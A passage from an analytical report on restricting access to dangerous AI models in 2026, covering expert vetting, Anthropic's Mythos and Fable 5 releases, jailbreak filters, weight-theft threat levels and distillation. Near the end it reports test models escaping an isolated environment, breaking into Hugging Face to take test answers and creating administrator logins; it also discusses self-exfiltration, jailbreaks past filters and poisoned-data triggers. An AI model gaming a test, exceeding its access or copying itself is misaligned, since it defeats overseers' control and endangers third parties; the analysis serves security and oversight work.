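The risk of giving experts access to Heron depends on what makes it dangerous. If the danger is that novices could use it to learn to produce a known pathogen, an experienced virologist would gain little from it. Giving her access therefore adds little risk, and she can tell the developer whether its instructions would work. But if Heron can help specialists create something that nobody could make before, virologists are among the few people who could use it that way, so a list of experts would include some of the people most able to do harm. Meta postponed its full assessment of this second danger for Muse Spark, so it would have had little basis for deciding how safe a list of biologists was.

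Computer security has more ways of recognising experts than most fields. Testers can take examinations in offensive techniques, and public registers credit people who discover flaws. Anthropic accepts both as evidence from firms that apply for its "Red Team Access", which is for people who look for weaknesses in systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. These records prove skill, and a background check can reveal a criminal past, but neither shows how somebody would respond to blackmail.

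*Asymmetry by Design* mostly selects organisations, based on how securely they could use the model and how much damage would follow if attackers disabled them or the services that depend on them. By this standard, a large maker of operating systems would rank ahead of a brilliant independent researcher. That may be sensible for protecting computers, but it means that the "experts" are chosen partly because they work for a well-run company.

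Some people who aren't experts also need access. Account administrators can usually give themselves any access they want, so Anthropic counts all of them towards the limits of 75 and 25. A developer that counted only scientists would undercount the people with access.

### Vetting and supervising outsiders

*Asymmetry by Design* describes how a developer might give an outside organisation access to a restricted model. The applicant explains what it wants to do and names the people who will do it. The developer checks that the organisation legally exists, examines its security and checks the named people's backgrounds. Approved users log in with a physical security key, and for the most dangerous models they may have to work at a secured terminal in a guarded building. The developer can end access when the task is finished or repeat the checks at intervals.

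In Anthropic's programme the requirements rise with the kind of access:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malicious software. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** is open only to organisations. They must carry out background checks, control their employees' devices and show evidence of their work, such as an accreditation or a redacted test report. Anthropic aims for two weeks but is currently taking longer because of high demand.
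- **Specialized Access** is for teams that test systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government and sets no target date.

Anthropic also considers where an applicant works and for whom. In an earlier version of the page, also called *Cyber Verification Program*, the company listed the risk that somebody could divert the model's abilities to another use or force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic was more cautious towards firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable but are matters of judgement, so Anthropic could still refuse an applicant who met every technical requirement.

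One weakness is that applicants attest to their own security controls, such as background checks and restrictions on outgoing network traffic. A company can be honest and still be wrong about how well its controls work. Hurel and colleagues recommend a mandatory assessment of an outside tester's security before the developer grants access. That would be more reliable, but it would add cost and delay, which would be hardest on small firms.

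Supervision has to continue after approval. Anthropic's programme normally includes human review when automatic monitoring flags a request, and the company can narrow or withdraw access. Hurel and colleagues recommend login credentials that expire automatically, because people often keep access after a contract has ended. They also recommend that testers who need to see the weights work in an environment from which they cannot export anything. The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model is a good argument for this. Meta sent approved researchers a copy of the model that they could duplicate, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

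A developer can also let more people benefit from a model without giving them access to it. Anthropic allows approved security firms to apply to run its models on behalf of customers. The customer receives a finished report or repaired code that the firm's staff have reviewed, but never sends requests to the model. The developer then has to vet and monitor the firm, but not the firm's customers.

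### What a short list costs

Whoever controls the access list decides which companies get an advantage. A software maker with access to Heron could secure its products months before a competitor. Hurel and colleagues quote earlier researchers who warned that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research". Government involvement may shift this power without reducing it. O'Brien reports that in June 2026 OpenAI limited a new model to customers approved by the Trump administration, and said that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the government's "trusted partner" programme as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America.

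Published criteria would help, because a rejected applicant could see which requirement it had failed. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that an independent body could accredit users, especially where an applicant competes with the developer. This would make favouritism harder, though the body would have to be independent of the developer's largest customers as well as the developer.

Defenders without access to the model remain exposed. Water utilities, schools and hospitals are frequent targets with little money for security, and they are unlikely to be among the first twenty or even the first thousand users. *Asymmetry by Design* warns of an "offensive overhang", in which attackers steal or develop similar abilities while most defenders still have nothing comparable. Such organisations do benefit indirectly from repairs to widely used software. The paper also proposes that the few people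 with access could attack other organisations' systems, with permission, and tell them what to fix. In September 2026, OpenAI announced *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which promises $1 billion for subsidised access, training and technical support. A small utility with nobody to install the repairs may need the training and support more than the model.

Restricting a model also reduces outside scrutiny, because fewer people can check the developer's claims about it and the developer chooses them. Independent testers can provide some of the missing scrutiny, but Hurel and colleagues report that some companies give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. Access to the weights probably gives testers the most accurate picture of the dangers, although it also makes theft easier. Letting testers work on the developer's own machines reduces that risk, but it doesn't stop a company from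 preferring testers who are easy to satisfy.

Finally, limiting outsiders' access does not address the risks of use inside the company. In 2023 the UK government listed harm during internal deployment, along with leaks and theft, as a danger of developing a high-risk model. Twenty researchers with an unrestricted Heron have an ability that nobody outside can match, and few people could notice if one of them abused it. The model could also do damage that none of them intended. If they let Heron write and run code on the company's network, it may be able to reach the machines that hold its own weights, and limiting the number of human users would not prevent it from copying them.

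## Limited releases in 2026 and how they were justified

Developers withheld models for safety reasons well before 2026. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of its text generator GPT-2, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages, and the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Anthropic had much firmer evidence of danger when it held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because the model had already found serious flaws in widely used software.

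### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan a general release. *Project Glasswing* (2026) argued that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic expected the same ability to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use it safely. The project would give defenders time to repair important software before that happened.

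Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on. They were eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others. They could use the model to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws, and to stage trial attacks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It asked partners to share lessons where they could, and promised to publish its own within 90 days.

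Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of the computer.

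Anthropic could describe the flaws in those three programs because the developers had already fixed them. For many other flaws, it published only a hash, a short code computed from a text. Anthropic can later release the full description and show that it matches the hash, which would confirm that the description existed in April. This was a responsible way to handle unrepaired flaws, but outsiders at first had to rely on Anthropic's word for most of the total.

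### How large the jump was

The UK government's AI Security Institute got access to the model and partly confirmed the claims about it. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found continued improvement on hacking puzzles and a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. A month after the announcement, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) described a measured reaction among security specialists, some of whom thought the wider alarm overblown. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cited outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits.

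In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published an outside review titled *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* The review treated exploiting a known flaw and finding an unknown one as separate skills because the evidence for them differs.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploitation into one index and drew a trend line through the scores of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen no difference between the two models because they looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. On one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, the released version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no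 other model had completed it.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also paying for an enormous search, which may explain the increase even if the new model was no better than the old one. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

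Epoch AI concluded that the gain in finding flaws was unclear, and that the model's main advantages in that task were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. These still save people a lot of checking. The clearest improvement was therefore in writing exploits, which attackers need and defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. This supports Anthropic's decision to restrict the model more than it supports the company's suggestion that defenders were getting a wholly new ability to find flaws.

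### The reported unauthorised access

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

The rest comes from a Bloomberg report of 21 April, which drew on documents and one person familiar with the matter. According to Reuters' summary, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), members of a private online chat gained access on the first day and kept using the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) adds that the group guessed the model's online location from details about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. If this is right,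 the weak point was a supplier, and a shorter list of partner companies would not have helped. The reports describe use of the hosted model, and none mentions a copy of the weights.

### The general release of Fable 5

On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The first group had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop". On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

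Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for Glasswing members. Fable 5, the public version, adds classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or for signs of distillation. When a classifier detects one of these, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

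At first, Fable 5 also passed some requests about building advanced AI to a weaker model, but without notifying the user. AI researchers found this in the model's safety documentation and objected. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed within days to make the switch visible.

Several tests supported Anthropic's claim that the filters were strong. The filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks when testers did not try to evade them. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known ways of getting past safeguards and got no help with single harmful requests. In over 1,000 hours of a public bounty scheme, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. However, the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, which is a good reason not to treat the filters as a solution. Anthropic thought that preventing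 every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It relied on making them slow and costly to develop, and began keeping records of all use for 30 days to catch people who succeeded.

### What had changed since April

Mythos 5 was no less dangerous than Mythos Preview. In its safety documentation for the two models, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 modestly higher on hacking tasks. Epoch AI lists CyScenarioBench scores of 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 29.2% for Mythos Preview; Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 later scored 0.5%. Anthropic had also become more worried about biology, and now thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Rivals had come closer, which reduces what an attacker gains from any one model, but Anthropic still expected them to need another 6 to 12 months to match Mythos 5.

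Anthropic did change the safeguards. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. The new filters block the dangerous abilities, along with a good deal of harmless work in the same fields. With the filters on, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 at hacking. The public therefore received a model that was better at programming, research and office work, while the hacking ability that had justified the restriction remained limited to vetted users. Anthropic could perhaps have released a version like this in April if the filters had been ready.

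This is hard to reconcile with the statement of 2 June. Testers had been attacking Fable's safeguards for weeks by then, so Anthropic must already have known a good deal about how well they worked. The company may have been waiting for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and then settled for strong ones. It admitted at launch that the filters were stricter than ideal. But the earlier statement described robust safeguards as still missing, and Anthropic did not explain what had happened during the week.

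Commercial pressure probably affected the timing. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, even if that meant overly broad safeguards. A model limited to about 200 organisations, partly for free, earns far less than one on general sale. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Limited computing capacity may also have contributed to the restriction in April, but Anthropic never gave it as a reason, so this is only a guess. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much per token as Fable 5, and Anthropic still rationed Fable on its subscription plans because it expected very high demand.

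On the public evidence, better safeguards made the release possible, and Anthropic accepted such blunt ones because it wanted to sell the model. The prospect of a release was also a reason to assign so many people to the filters.

### The government's order

Three days after the launch, the US government barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

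The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers whose prompts got past Fable's safeguards and led it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, had reached a similar view after reviewing an analysis of Fable.

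Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that if one narrow jailbreak was enough to recall a product, no leading developer could release anything. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and transparent procedures. The objection is reasonable up to a point, but a government that sees one way past the filters cannot immediately know how many more there are, and the case for releasing Fable depended entirely on those filters.

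Anthropic then trained another classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming work more often. The government cleared Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards so that officials could test both before release.

The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would rate each technique by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, because other models could already do the same.

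### Who can use the unfiltered versions

In August Anthropic made Mythos 5's hacking abilities available to more defenders, partly through security companies' products, and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports. In October it replaced Glasswing's single list with the three kinds of access in its Cyber Verification Program and moved Glasswing members to the most permissive kind.

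Anthropic lets users write exploits and build attack tools only with Red Team Access or higher, and research the most severe techniques only with Specialized Access. It forbids some requests for everyone, such as help with extortion, election interference or the mass destruction of data. If an organisation using the developer console has more people with Red Team or Specialized Access than its limit allows, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

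OpenAI's three levels of cybersecurity access differ mainly in how much exploit work the model will do. OpenAI also limited access to its Astra model. According to Axios, OpenAI said on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it would soon release the model broadly but would at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Meta's 2025 framework, by contrast, would have stopped development of a critical model and limited access to a small number of experts, although the two companies define "critical" differently.

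Both companies have also planned exceptions for biologists. OpenAI announced a special access programme alongside GPT-5 in August 2025, under which vetted customers in fields such as biodefence could use a version that refused less, while OpenAI could still act against accounts that misused it. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that a small number of researchers from life science organisations would get Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry filters. The cybersecurity filters would stay on, so these researchers would not also get help with hacking. Researchers need the exception because the public version passes most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. In one test, Anthropic's strongest models outperformed specialised software at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a skill needed both for gene therapy research and for designing a dangerous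 virus.

Google took part in Glasswing as a user and also offered the preview to participants through its cloud service. For its Muse models, Meta instead relied on safeguards for users in general. This means Meta doesn't have to vet users, but a legitimate security team has no obvious way to get a less restricted model.

### The pause on new releases

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. In the same essay, he announced a delay in training and argued that the size of AI's risks depends on developers' choices, including which safeguards they build and whether they will hold a model back.

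In June Anthropic released a model with filters it knew were too broad and promised to refine them afterwards. Under the pause, it has to improve the filters before general release, though it seems that it could still give new models to vetted users. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough, and it still has the same commercial reasons to release early.

### Restricting a discovery

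While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found, with the models' help, weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Both companies are strengthening safeguards so that their models, including those used only internally, do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

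Their main justification is that a repair exists but will take time. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a patch to one program would not remove them. Organisations have to move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods that rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

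Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes two attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. The difference suggests that it is sensible to publish a weakness if nobody relies on the broken method and to withhold it if many people do.

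Secrecy has drawbacks here too. Outside cryptographers cannot check the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat to the public. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the statement appeared. Like other know-how, the findings are harder to protect than weights, and other researchers may make the same discovery. The companies themselves cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from pursuing it.

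### How long the restrictions lasted

| Restriction | Began | Ended | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No general release of a model in the Mythos class | 7 April 2026 | 9 June, after nine weeks | Filters that Anthropic judged strong enough |
| Hacking abilities of those models for vetted users only | 7 April 2026 | Still in force in December | Nothing so far, though Anthropic has admitted many more users |
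| Fable 5 offline for everyone | 12 June 2026 | 1 July, after 19 days | The government lifted its order after Anthropic had added a filter |
| Astra's strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers only | September 2026 | OpenAI called the limit initial | To be decided by OpenAI |
| No general release of new frontier models by Anthropic | November 2026 | Still in force in December | Better misuse filters, if Anthropic keeps to its condition |
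| Cryptography findings kept secret | By 5 December 2026 | Still in force | Probably the move to post-quantum methods |

Anthropic never put Mythos Preview itself on general sale. It needed the nine weeks to build a version it was willing to sell, so their length is weak evidence of how long the hacking ability will remain dangerous.

A restriction can also end without the developer's consent, if somebody else publishes the weights of a comparable model. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models had already made it pointless to debate who should have access. That was probably premature, given the lead Epoch AI had measured two weeks earlier. But Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have models of this class between December 2026 and June 2027, and some might release theirs without safeguards.

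## What weight theft is and which attackers to plan for

Restricting who may use Heron does not stop someone who has a copy of its weights. Exfiltration means copying a model's weights out of the developer's systems without permission, whether the copier is an outsider, an employee or the model itself. An engineer who is allowed to read the weights still exfiltrates them if she sends them to a competitor without permission. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat insiders who pass on know-how the same way.

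### Exfiltration and its neighbours

People also speak of a "stolen" model after several other events, although each leaves the other party with something different.

| Event | What the other party gets | Does Meta's clause for critical models cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration | A working copy of Heron | Yes, in both versions |
| Distillation | A different model that has learned some of Heron's abilities from its answers | Probably not |
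| Leak of source code or know-how | Help with building other models | Arguably in 2025, not in 2026 |
| Theft of a login | Use of Heron until the developer closes the account | Arguably in 2025; in 2026 only if the login gives access to the weights |
| Intended open release | A working copy, with permission | No |

Weights and know-how are useful to different thieves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief can use a weight file immediately, without further research. A stolen training method doesn't include a model, but a company with enough chips and engineers can apply it to every model it builds afterwards. The method may therefore be worth more than Heron to a rich competitor, and almost nothing to a criminal who wants Heron's help next week. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them.

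RAND (2024) counts distillation as a way of stealing weights, since its definition includes mimicking them. This makes sense if the aim is to protect the developer's investment, but distillation and copying the weight file need different defences. A billion tokens of Heron's answers take up about four or five gigabytes, compared with 1.6 terabytes for the weight file, and they leave the network in the same way as any customer's answers. An alarm for terabyte-sized transfers would therefore never go off. The distiller also gets only the answers Heron gives. If the filters block questions about pathogens, the new model will learn little about pathogens from Heron, whereas someone who copies the weight file gets everything in it.

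Meta's 2025 clause mentions hacking as well as exfiltration, and hacking could include a break-in that takes only source code or a login. The 2026 clause covers only access to the weights, but that includes tampering, such as an intruder planting hidden behaviour in Heron without taking a copy. Neither version naturally covers distillation, because a customer who sends requests and keeps the answers has not broken into anything. The old rule limiting access to a small number of experts would have prevented most distillation as a side effect, if "access" included using the model.

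### Five levels of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and sorted attacks into five classes by the resources behind them. Each class has a matching security level (SL), the protection that would probably stop an operation of that size. The budgets below are upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Whom it should stop | People | Time | Budget | What they have at the start |
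|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Their own equipment for attacks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major infrastructure for attacks or, for insiders, access to the company |
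| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State infrastructure, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, some years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The attacker's budget rises tenfold from SL1 to SL2 but a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5. These figures understate what states can do because they leave out earlier spending. For example, a criminal group may have to buy a way into a browser for $500,000, while an intelligence service may already have one that it developed for other operations and can reuse at little extra cost.

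The classes describe operations, so the same state can appear in two rows. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each carry out more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind in a year, but only a handful of the largest kind. Whether Heron needs SL5 therefore depends on how badly such a state wants to steal it. A state might not use one of its few largest operations on a model that is slightly better than its rivals, but it probably would for one that could break into military networks.

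RAND's security levels don't cover insiders until SL3. A developer at SL2 would probably stop a professional hacker, but RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures differ.

RAND also words its definitions less confidently at higher levels. An SL3 system can "likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the largest operations. Stopping most attacks may not be enough if there are many of them. Suppose SL4 defences stop nine in ten standard operations by state agencies. If several agencies make a total of ten independent attempts on Heron in a year, there is about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. The defences would have to stop 99 in 100 to bring this below 10%.

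The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the measures RAND lists for SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024, though it has since published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for data centres meant to reach that level.

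### Choosing the attacker for Heron

RAND doesn't say which level a given model needs. A developer can work this out from what makes the model dangerous. If Heron could teach a novice to produce a known pathogen, one resentful employee could cause the harm by posting the weights online, so the developer needs at least SL3. A state with its own weapons scientists would gain much less from such a model. If Heron's main danger is its skill at hacking, intelligence agencies are among the most likely thieves, so SL3 is too low.

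Keeping criminals out may not be enough in the pathogen case either, since a state that stole Heron for its own use could lose its copy. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, and a foreign intelligence service might guard Heron no better.

An operation that takes years has to begin before anyone knows what Heron will be able to do, so its first target is the company rather than the model. Such intruders often stay in a network for years before anybody finds them, and they could already be inside when tests show that Heron is critical. Tying security measures to a risk threshold, as Meta does, may work against criminals who turn up once there is something worth stealing, but the measures may come too late against a state that is already inside.

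RAND mostly assumes that a state attacker is foreign and has to work in secret. A company will find it much harder to protect weights from its own government if that government's intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations.

### Routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Most of them belong to four broad classes:

- **Intrusion:** attackers get in through flaws in software, stolen logins or badly configured systems.
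- **People:** they bribe, blackmail or trick employees, or get one of their own hired.
- **Suppliers:** they compromise software, equipment or services that the developer buys from others.
- **Physical access:** they reach the machines themselves, in the worst case by an armed break-in.

The rest include eavesdropping and methods specific to AI, such as distillation. RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 methods against real systems. Eight of the methods are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a security team that has only dealt with criminals may not have planned for them.

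Strong security in one area does not make up for weak security in another, because a thief needs only one way in. Heron's developer could guard its main data centre perfectly and still have the model stolen if an engineer had left a second copy on a poorly protected test server. Meta's inventory of weights, which includes a search for missing copies, is therefore more important than it may seem.

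### The public record

Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights up to December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since. The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA, one of the two leaks RAND cites, doesn't fit the definition of exfiltration well, because approved researchers already had copies, so nobody had to take the weights from Meta's systems.

Other incidents fell short of weight theft. The US case against a former Google employee concerned trade secrets about data centres. The people who reportedly got into Mythos Preview through a contractor used the model on Anthropic's service. In May 2026, attackers compromised TanStack, a widely used open-source software library, and through it reached two OpenAI employees' devices. According to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*, OpenAI said that the intruders got into some of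 its source code repositories but took only a limited set of login credentials. Stolen credentials can enable a larger theft, though there is no sign that these did.

The lack of a confirmed theft is better evidence that criminals and activists haven't stolen model weights than that intelligence services haven't. A criminal who stole Heron would probably try to sell it or demand a ransom, and an activist might post it online, so other people would soon hear about it. An intelligence service would keep quiet, and because it would copy the file, the original would still be in place. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public.

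A short calculation shows the difference. Let p be the chance that a theft has happened, as someone would have estimated it before looking at the record, and h the chance that such a theft would stay hidden. After hearing of no theft, that person should revise the estimate to

chance of a hidden theft = (p × h) ÷ (p × h + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 30% both for criminals and for states. If a theft by criminals would stay hidden one time in five, the silence lowers the estimate to about 8%. For states, if a theft would stay hidden nine times in ten, the estimate falls only to about 28%. These figures are invented, but with any plausible figures, the silence is weak evidence against theft by states.

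It is also weak evidence about the future. Until recently, the best models were less useful to an attacker than Heron would be, so fewer people had reason to risk stealing one. A company that wanted a leading model's abilities could also use distillation, which was cheaper.

### The distillation campaigns

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The models include versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies think the Chinese government likely knew about this.

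Distillation is an ordinary technique, and Meta uses it to make a small open model from its own flagship. The agencies complain that these companies broke the American developers' terms of use, got around their regional restrictions and hid their identities, partly by using resellers. Distillation let the companies build their models faster and more cheaply, and the agencies call it the "critical core" of the companies' development. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, however, attribute DeepSeek's competitive results at least partly to innovations in its methods.

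Some details of the warning are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI only released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or combined several campaigns into one. The mistake does not undermine the general accusation, but it is a reason to treat the lists of models with caution.

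The agencies also report that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. If they are right, Fable's filters against distillation didn't stop Moonshot. But Fable's other filters should have kept most of its hacking ability out of the answers. Moonshot would have needed an unfiltered version or the weights to get that ability. Good filters may therefore make the weights more attractive to steal, because they block an easier way to get the model's dangerous abilities.

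The agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, share what they find with other developers, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. None of this would protect Heron's weights. Even a developer that fully secured the weights could still lose much of Heron's commercial value to a competitor that questioned the model at length and trained its own model on the answers.

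### The model as insider

If Heron writes and runs code on its developer's network, often with its own logins, its position is similar to an employee's. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a paper on European AI rules, describes self-exfiltration as a model copying itself, or enabling its own redeployment or continued operation, outside the environment its provider controls.

RAND's list of 38 methods doesn't include a model copying itself, and such a model is hard to place on the scale. A typical insider has access but limited skill and money, while a foreign agency has the skill but has to find a way in. Heron could have an insider's access and the hacking skill of a professional team, and the company might be running thousands of copies of it at once. Measures designed for a disgruntled researcher might not contain it.

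In other ways, a model is easier to control than a person. The developer decides which systems it can reach, can record everything it does and can switch it off. To escape, Heron would also have to move 1.6 terabytes without setting off an alarm and find enough computing power elsewhere to run on. Both would be hard, though a human accomplice could help with either.

A model could also help a thief without having any aim of its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that attackers might plant training data that makes a model collect or send out secrets when triggered. A more ordinary risk is that a coding assistant with access to most of a company's files might show confidential work to employees who aren't allowed to see it.

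In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment without permission. According to OpenAI (2026), the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark for hacking skills, and had weakened their refusals for the test. The environment was meant to be highly isolated, with no direct internet connection. The models found an unknown flaw in software they were allowed to use, reached the internet through it, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they took solutions to the test from a database. Fortune (2026) stresses that the models were trying to pass the test and had no malicious intent.

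Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud and credentials for several internal systems. In a separate test the same day, another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator login.

The models took test answers and credentials, but this was not weight theft, and neither OpenAI nor Axios reports that they copied any weights. However, a weight thief would look for the same kind of access, and the models got it while only trying to get a good score. An insider threat programme that looks for resentment or money trouble would have found no warning signs.

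OpenAI shut down the prototype, encrypted it and removed researchers' access to it. This probably lost the company few sales, since it had never meant to release that model. OpenAI also introduced strict controls on its infrastructure while the flaws were being repaired, and said the controls would slow its research.

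## What "technically feasible" means and what can be built now

OpenAI could lock away the prototype that broke out of its test environment in July because it had no plans to release it. A model that staff and customers use every day is harder to protect. How much of that protection is "technically feasible" depends on which of four things the phrase means:

- **Possible in principle:** nothing in physics or mathematics rules the measure out, and somebody has a credible design for it.
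- **Possible with products on sale:** the developer can buy the equipment, or build it from parts that exist today.
- **Possible in the time available:** the developer can finish before it needs the protection.
- **Possible while work continues:** researchers can still improve the model and customers can still use it.

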